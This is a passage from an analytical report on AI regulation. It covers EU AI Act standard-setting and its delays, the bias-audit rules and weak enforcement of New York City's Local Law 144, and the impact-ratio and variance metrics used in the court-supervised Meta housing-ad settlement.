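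The European Commission replied that it held no official statistics on the point, but cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This figure may conflict less with the campaigners' count than it seems to, because the same person might be listed as an independent in the questionnaire and as a consultant in the count. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to declare their clients for this reason. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the questionnaire's results are on an internal platform that requires a login, and the platform's list of members shows only which national body appointed each expert.

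A headcount is also only a rough guide to influence, because an employee paid to take part can attend every drafting meeting, while a charity's volunteer may manage one in five. According to the Commission's evaluation of the standards system, which covers more than AI, civil society groups still struggle with the length of the process, its cost and a shortage of specialist skills.

Four organisations have a recognised role in representing wider interests, and all of them follow the AI work:

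| Organisation | Represents | Role in JTC 21 | Average EU funding a year, for all standards work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | Leads the group drafting the risk and quality management standards | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | Mainly monitors | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Trade unions | Leads the task group on inclusiveness | €366,000 |

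Other participants include 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of public equality bodies, so industry does not write the standards alone. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to that standard from the start. But the national standards bodies hold the formal vote, so ANEC can only argue for a stricter limit. People such as emergency callers or benefit claimants take part only through whichever organisation happens to represent them.

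The Commission argues that industry should have a central role because the work needs technical expertise and companies will be the main users of the standards. It rejected the campaigners' suggestion of rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude every company that sells AI. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but the complaint also made the milder request that the experts' employers be published. The Commission replied only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

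### Public access after the 2024 ruling

Standards organisations earn money by selling their documents, so for years people had to pay to read rules with legal effects. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, brought a case over toy-safety standards. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest requires the Commission to disclose them on request.

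The European Commission interprets the ruling as applying to a standard only after its reference has appeared in the Official Journal. In its view, drafts, minutes and agendas are not law before then, and it must refuse access to them if disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The organisations' rules keep working documents within the committee, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else took part.

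In the letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, notes that the Court took no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants, so the legal question remains open. It matters because the published standard shows what the committee decided but not which companies wanted it or what alternatives they defeated. For example, a reader of the risk-management standard could see that it sets no acceptable risk levels, but not whether anybody had proposed any.

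The standard-makers reply that everyone can comment during the enquiry. In an annex to the Commission's answer, CEN and CENELEC add that they have done more than usual for AI, with a dedicated website and a newsletter on inclusiveness that had about 500 subscribers. These are real opportunities, but they mostly suit people who already know the committee exists.

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it subjects standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them. She also encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. The decision weakens the claim that nobody in public office supervises the process, but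 it doesn't give the public a right to know who takes part.

### How missing standards delayed the law

The first request gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025, but no standard was ready by then. In October, with the high-risk duties less than a year away, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a draft could skip the formal vote after a successful enquiry. The organisations called this "an exceptional and temporary measure". According to the law firm CMS, a smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts, and several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus.

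Skipping the vote on a draft particularly disadvantages outsiders, because JTC 21 will then address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. If ANEC objected that the risk standard ought to limit errors for each group of callers, the first version could come out unchanged and still create a presumption of compliance. Skipping the vote is meant to speed up enforcement, but it would then weaken the enquiry, which CEN and CENELEC cite when critics call the process closed.

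In November 2025, the Commission also sent the European Parliament and Council its Digital Omnibus proposal, which would have started the high-risk duties only once standards or other support tools were available, or on a final date if they never were. The Parliament and Council kept the final dates but removed the link to standards and support tools. The duties for the uses listed in the Act were postponed by 16 months to December 2027, and those for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover were postponed by a year to August 2028 (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The amendment took effect six days before the first of these duties would have begun.

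In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to member states as well as to late standards. Member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities and arrangements for assessing AI systems, so some would have had trouble enforcing the rules on time even if every standard had been finished.

The Commission described its amendments as "technical in nature" and prepared no impact assessment, arguing that there were no policy options worth comparing. It estimated that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million, and expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights because the duties themselves would stay the same. But someone whom a benefits system wrongly rejects in early 2027 might be worse off because those duties would not yet apply. The postponement shifted a burden from companies to such people, and calling it technical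 is a clearer case of displacement than most of what JTC 21 has done. The displacement was only partial, because elected legislators debated the delay and voted for it.

### Whether the duties needed standards

Defenders of technical work can treat this history as proof that a duty without a specification cannot be enforced. Their strongest evidence is that a legislature committed to the law chose to delay these duties. But the amending law gives a more modest reason for the delay: missing standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. By setting fixed new dates, the Parliament and Council also accepted that the duties might one day apply without standards.

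European regulators have enforced equally vague duties before. The EU's data protection law requires "appropriate" security without naming a tool, and in 2020 the British regulator used it to fine British Airways £20 million for failing to protect the details of more than 400,000 customers. An authority could likewise act against a company that sold ambulance software with no risk management. However, the airline's fine came two years after the breach, and the AI Act is meant to make providers find problems before anyone gets hurt. To do that, providers need to know in advance which tests are good enough. The enforceability reply is therefore right about prevention but overstated as a claim about enforcement in general.

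Blaming the technical work for holding up the law would also be misleading, because lawmakers chose to rely on standards that did not exist and set a date before anyone knew how long they would take. This resembles the immature-mandate objection, except that the result was a delay rather than a bad tool. Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when suitable standards are missing. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, though it said it might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Common specifications would at least have made a public authority responsible for the decisions about acceptable risk, but the Commission would have needed much of the expertise that is now in JTC 21.

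The first standard has since been published. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, remarking that it "changes everything". According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. It covers the quality management system, the procedures a company uses to run its AI work. A company that follows the standard is presumed to have sound procedures, but the presumption doesn't extend to whether its software ranks calls accurately.

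The standards that deal more directly with harm are further from completion. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in preparation. The published documents include competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, while the risk-management standard is still a draft. The AI Standards Hub lists another draft, prEN 18283, on measuring and managing bias. The risk-management draft's requirements also incorporate an unfinished standard for logging, transparency and human oversight.

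EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry to the Official Journal. At the same pace, the risk-management standard would be ready in mid-2027, leaving providers roughly half a year to apply it before the first deadline in December 2027. If the Commission sends the standard back because it leaves too much to providers, they could easily reach that deadline without it.

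## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have some of their hiring software tested every year for racial and sex bias and to publish the results. No government had previously required such audits of commercial software. The city's own rules specify the calculation, so New York, unlike the EU, did not have to wait for a standards committee. But the rules do not define an unacceptable result, and they leave employers to decide whether the law covers them.

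### What Local Law 144 requires

The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people for a job or a promotion, but only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment.

The detailed rules, which DCWP (2023) adopted after two drafts and two public hearings, define that word narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), it applies only when an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. A company that bases 60% of its decision on a program's CV score and 40% on an interview therefore needs an audit,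 while a company that uses the same program but reverses the weights does not.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates in the city which qualifications or characteristics the software assesses. Candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer need not offer one unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

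Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. It adds that the law does not make clear whether each tool, applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation.

The required test is mostly arithmetic. For software that picks candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each group's applicants who were selected, called the selection rate. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If the software only scores candidates, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

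The audits compare men and women, the racial and ethnic categories in federal employment reports, and combinations of the two, such as Black women. Auditors do not have to examine age or disability, so a New York bias audit would not have revealed that software used by iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, automatically rejected older applicants. The company agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over the software.

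### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio comes from American employment law. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.8, which just meets the rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal agency in this field, calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

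A low ratio does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer can defend a practice by showing that the job requires it. For example, a haulage company that hires only people with a lorry licence may select far fewer women and still have a good defence. The former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question to ask of any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

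New York adopted the calculation without the threshold. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.3 has complied with Local Law 144 and can keep using the software. Other discrimination laws still apply, so a low ratio might lead to a federal investigation or a private lawsuit. A federal investigation became less likely in April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give cases based on adverse impact a low priority. Burrows describes this change as an attack on a foundational civil rights protection.

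### What an impact ratio leaves out

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and software selects some of them for interview. Of these applicants, 100 men and 30 women are qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 70 | 21 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 9 |
| Share of all applicants selected | 40% | 30% |
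| Share of qualified applicants selected | 70% | 70% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 10% | 12.9% |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 87.5% | 70% |

The impact ratio is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75, which is below four-fifths. Yet a qualified woman has the same chance of an interview as a qualified man. A critic could accurately cite the impact ratio against the employer, and the employer could accurately respond that qualified men and women have equal chances.

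Software that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would have a lower impact ratio, 0.60, because it would choose 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The employer could also raise the original ratio to 0.8 by turning away five more men, without selecting any more women.

### Why the error rates cannot all match

Equal treatment of qualified people is only one idea of fairness. Another is that unqualified men and women should be equally likely to be selected for an interview by mistake. A third is that selection should be equally good evidence of ability for men and women. The software in the example does not meet the second or third standard.

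An engineer could try to correct this by reducing the number of women wrongly selected from nine to seven. Unqualified women would then have a 10% chance of selection, the same as unqualified men, but only 75% of the selected women would be qualified, compared with 87.5% of the selected men. Reducing the number to three would raise the women's figure to 87.5%, but an unqualified woman's chance of selection would fall to 4.3%, less than half that of an unqualified man. Each correction would also lower the impact ratio, first to 0.70 and then to 0.60.

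No amount of adjustment will remove this conflict. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in a 2017 paper, using a relationship that holds for any group:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

Here p is the share of the group that is qualified, t is the share of qualified people selected, v is the share of selected people who are qualified, and f is the share of unqualified people selected. If t and v are the same for men and women but p differs, f must differ too. With t at 70% and v at 87.5%, the formula gives an f of 10% for the men and 4.3% for the women. The exceptions are trivial or unattainable. For instance, software that makes no errors has an f of zero for both groups.

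Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores at about the same time. Their proof helps explain how both sides in the dispute over the COMPAS risk score could defend their positions with accurate figures.

The mathematics shows that someone has to choose a measure, but not which one to choose. Qualified applicants have the most to gain from equal treatment of the qualified. An employer may care more about v, because interviewing unsuitable people wastes time. A selected woman may also care about v if managers start to assume that the software lets weaker women through. The impact ratio suits people who suspect that the whole process works against them, because it shows a gap without relying on the employer's view of who was qualified.

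These interests compete, so choosing among them is a matter of policy. New York made this choice fairly openly, through an elected council and a public agency that held hearings, which weakens the displacement objection to the metric. The objection applies more strongly to the choice of what to leave out. Gerchick and colleagues cite research on the public comments which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool and contributed to the omission of age, disability and pregnancy.

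### Who counts as qualified

The example assumes that the employer knows who is qualified. In practice, an employer has to infer this from records such as managers' ratings of past employees or earlier hiring decisions, which may contain the bias that the test is supposed to find. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program trained on ten years of CVs, mostly from men, because it marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

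Suppose that 50 of the 100 women in the example could do the job well, the same proportion as among the men, but biased ratings had led the employer to class 20 of those 50 as unqualified. The software selected nine women from the "unqualified" group. Even if all nine were among those 20, it would have selected only 30 of the 50 capable women, or 60%, compared with 70% of the capable men. The equality in the table would result from the biased ratings.

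The impact ratio would still be 0.75, because it depends only on who applied and who got through. The best argument for using such a crude measure in a law is that an employer cannot improve the figure by redefining merit. But the ratio cannot show whether a gap comes from the software, the employer's records or real differences among applicants, so someone has to investigate further.

### What employers published

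Wright and colleagues tested the law a few months after enforcement began. They randomly chose 391 employers from a list of 511, mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, spending up to half an hour on each company, as a determined job-seeker might. The researchers checked what the students found, then asked the employers whether the search had missed anything.

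Only 18 of the 391 employers (5%) had posted an audit report, and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may also have hidden an audit or never commissioned one. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York.

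The law was meant to let job-seekers make informed choices, but on this evidence it rarely did. The students often found nothing within the half-hour, and none of the published reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. No law required employers to publish the same figures for human recruiters, whose figures might have been worse.

Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in the audit reports they collected, of which only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all, and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. The second figure is higher partly because it counts audits rather than ratios, and an audit that reports many ratios needs only one below 0.8 to be included. The second collection was also larger and ran a year later. All of its low ratios involved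 race, either alone or combined with sex.

Employers may never have published the worst audit results. In interviews for a companion study to *Null Compliance*, people in the audit business said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below the four-fifths threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down a report that showed low ratios for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the software in the city.

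An employer's lawyer could reasonably advise keeping a bad result private. Posting it would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost much more than the city's fine, which the employer had little reason to expect anyway.

### How far to trust the figures

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits were missing this information for some applicants, and that in several audits the people left out far outnumbered those counted. To calculate how much these omissions could change the ratios, the researchers assumed that everyone with missing information belonged to one group and that the software had selected either none or all of them.

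In the earlier example, 50 extra applicants of unknown sex could put the women's selection rate anywhere from 20% (30 of 150) to 53% (80 of 150). With the men's rate fixed at 40%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.50 or as high as 1.33. Across the real audits that disclosed the number missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. Assuming instead that the missing applicants resembled the rest reduced the share to 28%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools were biased, but even 28% is too high for a published ratio of 0.85 to be reassuring.

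The median is another weak point, because employers set their own cut-offs and few would choose the median. If 100 men and 100 women receive scores and half of each group is above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a third of a man's.

Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same software, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, the rules allow test data, which 16% of the reports used. In one case, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret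 it.

The false-precision objection applies to the published ratios, and some companies made the problem worse with their own claims. One software vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of people in each group. An auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it had no demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

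### Enforcement and the Comptroller's review

DCWP mainly waited for complaints. As of September 2024 it had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This is unsurprising because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, let alone how much weight the employer gave it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. Timko and Schmidt describe the review's methods in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting Group, one of the firms that carry out the most bias audits under the law. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials at three city agencies, read their procedures, and phoned the city's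 311 helpline pretending to have complaints about hiring software. They also rechecked 32 companies the department had already reviewed.

Three-quarters of the test calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP had found one problem among the 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations. These involved audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies posted the results. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

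Nobody has fully investigated these 17 potential violations. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the comparison shows how poorly the department checked companies that were at least trying to comply. It doesn't show how many other companies should have published an audit but didn't.

The review also bears on whether the law or the department was at fault. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the department had that power and rarely used it.

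DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complainants, staff training, better records, checks that employers renew their audits every year, and demonstrations of the software where needed. But it declined to study why so few people complained, set up a way to find violations without complaints, or fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

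Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and appointed Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as the department's commissioner. In February, DCWP (2026) announced citywide inspections of employment agencies and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them. The campaign concerned exploitative practices, not hiring software, but it shows that the department can act against a whole industry without waiting for individual complaints.

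By April, the law firm Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) had advised companies in the city to reassess their compliance. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making was one of Levine's early priorities. In a speech shortly before an October council hearing on AI, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. But the city does not appear to have announced any penalty under Local Law 144 by early December.

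### Cover for employers or a weak law

One reading of this history is that the metric protected employers, who could reduce a discrimination complaint to a ratio, choose favourable data and announce that the software had passed. The city would also have benefited, because it seemed to have dealt with the problem. The journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service, "It looks like we're regulating AI, when, in reality, so few companies comply".

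If audits had been good protection, though, more employers would probably have published them. Companies that paid for an audit and then kept it private seem to have feared publishing the result. Most employers avoided scrutiny more simply, by publishing nothing and saying that the law did not apply. This supports the other reading, that the metric could reveal disparities but the law was easy for employers to avoid and the department seldom checked.

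The second reading explains more of the evidence, but it understates the metric's flaws. The use of the median, the pooled data and the treatment of missing applicants are defects in the measurement that would remain even if every employer in the city complied. Stricter enforcement alone would produce many more ratios that readers could not safely interpret.

Researchers have proposed fixes for both kinds of weakness. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the agency before using the software, and want auditors to report disparities at the cut-offs employers actually use. With these changes, an inspector could find a missing audit by checking the register.

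A minimum ratio is harder to get right. Wright and colleagues think one would improve the law even if it were arbitrary and blunt. But a ban on everything below 0.8 would outlaw the perfect software in the example above and allow the imperfect version once the employer had turned away five more men. A better rule would use a low ratio as a trigger, after which the employer would have to show that the software measured something the job required and that no less discriminatory method would work as well. Federal law already works roughly like this when somebody brings a case. The city can enforce Local Law 144 with fines, but only when an audit or notice is missing. A measure can have more force when a court backs it, as in the case of Meta's housing ads.

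### Whether audits displace stronger rules

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, argued more broadly in *Algorithmic Accountability*, part of a 2023 report, that audits should not be the main response to harmful AI. It said that narrow technical tests miss much of the setting in which people use a system, and can leave the public to find the harm. It added that an audit regime tends to assume companies are allowed to use the system, and that large technology companies are well placed to shape the audits. AI Now preferred to require companies to show that a system is not harmful before they use it, and to ban some uses altogether.

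The impact ratio illustrates the point about taking the system for granted, because it does not measure whether the software's judgments are any good. Software that chose applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio close to 1.0 if enough people applied. So might a program that claimed to judge character from facial expressions, even if its judgments were worthless. An applicant rejected by such a program would have good reason to object even if its published ratio were 0.98.

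Auditors reply that this is an argument for better audits. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe the city's tests as a minimum. They point to problems with the data, the choice of groups and the impact ratio itself, and hope that other cities and states will write better laws. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who have carried out these audits, proposes modeling them on financial audits. An auditor would check a company against criteria fixed in advance and give a formal opinion, which could cover how the company manages its software as well as its impact ratios.

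All of these people have a commercial interest in more auditing, and the comparison with accounting has a weakness, since the company being examined usually pays the examiner. A 2013 study by Esther Duflo and colleagues, based on an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, suggests that this conflict of interest can be corrected. Auditors chosen and paid by factories often reported pollution as just under the legal limit when it was above it. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more honestly and the factories reduced their pollution. New York requires auditors to be independent but lets employers choose and pay them.

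AI Now's claim about displacement also needs evidence that a stronger rule would otherwise have passed. Local Law 144 left existing discrimination law in place, so people kept their right to sue. Later state laws offer a little more evidence. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Illinois has since January 2026 prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for race or other protected characteristics. New York's law evidently did not stop Illinois from passing a stronger one. Connecticut's new law, which applies to hiring software from October 2027, requires notices but no bias audits. Its legislators also dropped an earlier plan to make employers give the main reasons for a rejection, so a law can end up weak even without an audit requirement.

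The examples of two states cannot establish what New York City's council would have done if nobody had proposed audits. A stronger rule, such as the Illinois law, still needs measurement because somebody has to establish that a discriminatory effect exists. As of June 2026, Illinois had postponed its detailed rules. An applicant there who suspects that hiring software is biased may have to bring a legal case before seeing the selection rates that a New York City employer with a covered tool is supposed to publish every year.

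## The settlement over discrimination in Meta's housing ads

In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled a lawsuit brought by the US government over how its software distributes housing ads. It agreed to make the people who saw each ad more closely match, by sex and estimated race, the people the advertiser had asked to reach. A court supervised its progress against numerical targets. New York's bias audits, by contrast, have no failing score, and the city seldom enforces them. The Meta settlement therefore tests the enforceability reply in its strongest form.

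### How an ad misses people its advertiser wanted

A landlord who advertises on Facebook chooses a target audience, but a small budget pays for only some of those people to see the ad. Meta's software decides which ones. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe the auction it runs whenever it has a chance to show someone an ad. Each competing ad gets a score:

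total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely that user is to respond, for example by clicking. Meta usually sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget. If women have tended to click on ads for a certain kind of flat, women will see more of those ads, whatever the landlord intended. Prices can also skew an audience, because when other advertisers bid heavily for women's attention, a small budget buys more views from men.

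*Discrimination through optimization* (2019), by Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues, demonstrated both effects from outside the company. The researchers used pairs of ads to separate the platform's choices from the advertiser's. Facebook reported the region of an ad's viewers but not their race, so the researchers built audiences in which the Black members lived in one set of regions and the white members in another. They could then infer a viewer's race from their region. They found that an ad's content and its budget each contributed significantly to the skew, even when the targeting was highly inclusive.

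The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had filed a complaint against Meta in August 2018 and formally charged the company in March 2019, a few days before the researchers published these results. The Justice Department's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022) lists three allegations under the Fair Housing Act: that Meta let advertisers include or exclude people by categories related to protected characteristics such as race; that it offered a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, partly by using those characteristics; and that its delivery software relied on those characteristics to predict who would respond to an ad. Meta denied the allegations and disputed that the Act applied to its conduct.

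The settlement dealt with the first two allegations mainly through bans, which need little measurement. Housing advertisers could no longer use targeting options related to protected groups or the tool for finding similar users. A private settlement in 2019 had allowed a modified version of that tool, but Imana and colleagues cite a later outside audit that found its audiences were still skewed. The third allegation was harder to settle with a ban because the skew came from predictions and prices that changed with every ad.

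### A system ordered before it existed

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), which the court entered on 27 June 2022, required Meta to develop a Variance Reduction System for housing ads but set no standard for how well it had to work. Meta and the department were to meet every month to discuss the company's tests, and had until mid-December to agree on targets. If they failed, the agreement would lapse at the end of the year and the government could go back to court. After a short extension, they reached a deal on 9 January 2023, which kept the settlement in force until 27 June 2026.

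The settlement required technology that nobody had finished, but the objection to mandating immature technology has little force here. The two sides set the targets after months of testing and raised them in stages, and the government kept the option of pursuing its lawsuit. The settlement resembles the American exhaust rules of 1970 more than Europe's duty to watermark text, because an official could tell from a number whether the system was working.

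Meta also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act. Its 2022 revenue was about $117 billion, so it took in the amount of the penalty roughly every half minute. The penalty is therefore very unlikely to have persuaded Meta to rebuild its ad delivery.

### Variance for one ad

The system compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the people in the eligible audience to whom Meta shows the housing ad. Variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each demographic group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's impressions (each display of the ad to one person).

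Suppose a letting agent advertises a flat, with these results:

| | Share of eligible audience | Share of impressions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55% | 64% | 9 points |
| African American | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Hispanic | 15% | 14% | 1 point |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The differences add up to 18 points, so the variance is 9%. Meta would have to move 9% of the impressions from white users to Black and Hispanic users to make the columns match. The ad meets a 10% limit but not a 5% limit.

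Black users received two-fifths fewer impressions than their share of the audience would imply, even though the variance was only 9%. Relative to their numbers, they saw the ad about half as often as white users. In New York's hiring audits, that would be an impact ratio of 0.52, well below four-fifths. The measure is even more lenient for smaller groups. If a group made up 8% of the eligible audience and never saw the ad, the variance could be only 8%.

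The formula also ignores the direction of the skew. Ten ads that each favour white users by nine points get the same result as five that favour white users and five that favour Black users by the same margin, although a Black home-seeker would be much worse off in the first case.

The agreement's baseline weights each eligible user by the number of ads they saw in the past month. If ten men saw 300 ads each and ten women saw 100 each, the men count for 75% of the eligible audience, and an ad that went to men 75% of the time would have no variance. This weighting makes sense for isolating the delivery software's effect, since heavy users have more chances to see any ad, but less sense for estimating who is looking for a home.

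### Estimating race and adjusting the bids

Meta knows the sex that users report in their profiles, but it does not ask for their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the area where the user lives. Meta assigns someone to a racial group if the estimated probability is at least 50%, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

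The errors are unlikely to be random. A Black family called Miller in a mostly white suburb will probably be classified as white, and families like that matter a good deal to the aims of a law meant partly to end segregation. If the software showed them fewer ads, the variance figure might not reveal it.

Once an ad is running, the system repeatedly measures its variance and raises or lowers the bid for particular users. The part that adjusts bids uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance to predict which change will bring the audience closer to the baseline. It does not receive any individual's sex or race. Advertisers do not see the adjustment or its effect on the price.

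### Targets and results

The targets set the share of housing ads that must stay within a given variance. The Justice Department (2023) listed them in a letter to the judge on behalf of both sides. The table compares the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which the letter describes as the vast majority, with the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

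| Share of ads within the limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met a second, slightly lower set of targets that covered every ad with at least 300 impressions. Smaller ads had no target.

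Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the outside reviewer. Meta proposed it and paid its fees, much as employers in New York choose and pay their auditors. However, the Justice Department could have rejected the choice and asked the court to decide. Meta reported on its compliance every four months, and Guidehouse had to verify each report or explain why it could not. It verified the reports for the period in which the final targets took effect and for the next two periods.

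Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each ad from totals that Meta supplied, and its results matched Meta's exactly in every category. It had no data on individual users, so it simulated ten million users and 10,000 housing ads to check how Meta drew its samples and estimated race. Counting every ad with doubtful data as a failure lowered the share of ads with at least 300 impressions that stayed within the 10% limit for race from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the 80.1% target. Raising the probability threshold for assigning someone a race from 50% to 60% changed the corresponding share among the simulated ads by about two percentage points.

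This is careful work, but most of it checks whether Meta calculated correctly. If Meta had miscounted who saw the ads, the recalculation would have reproduced the mistake. Guidehouse placed no ads of its own to check the counts. The agreement allowed Guidehouse to ask Meta for any further information it considered necessary, with the court settling disputes, so it had more power than its published method required.

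### A test from outside

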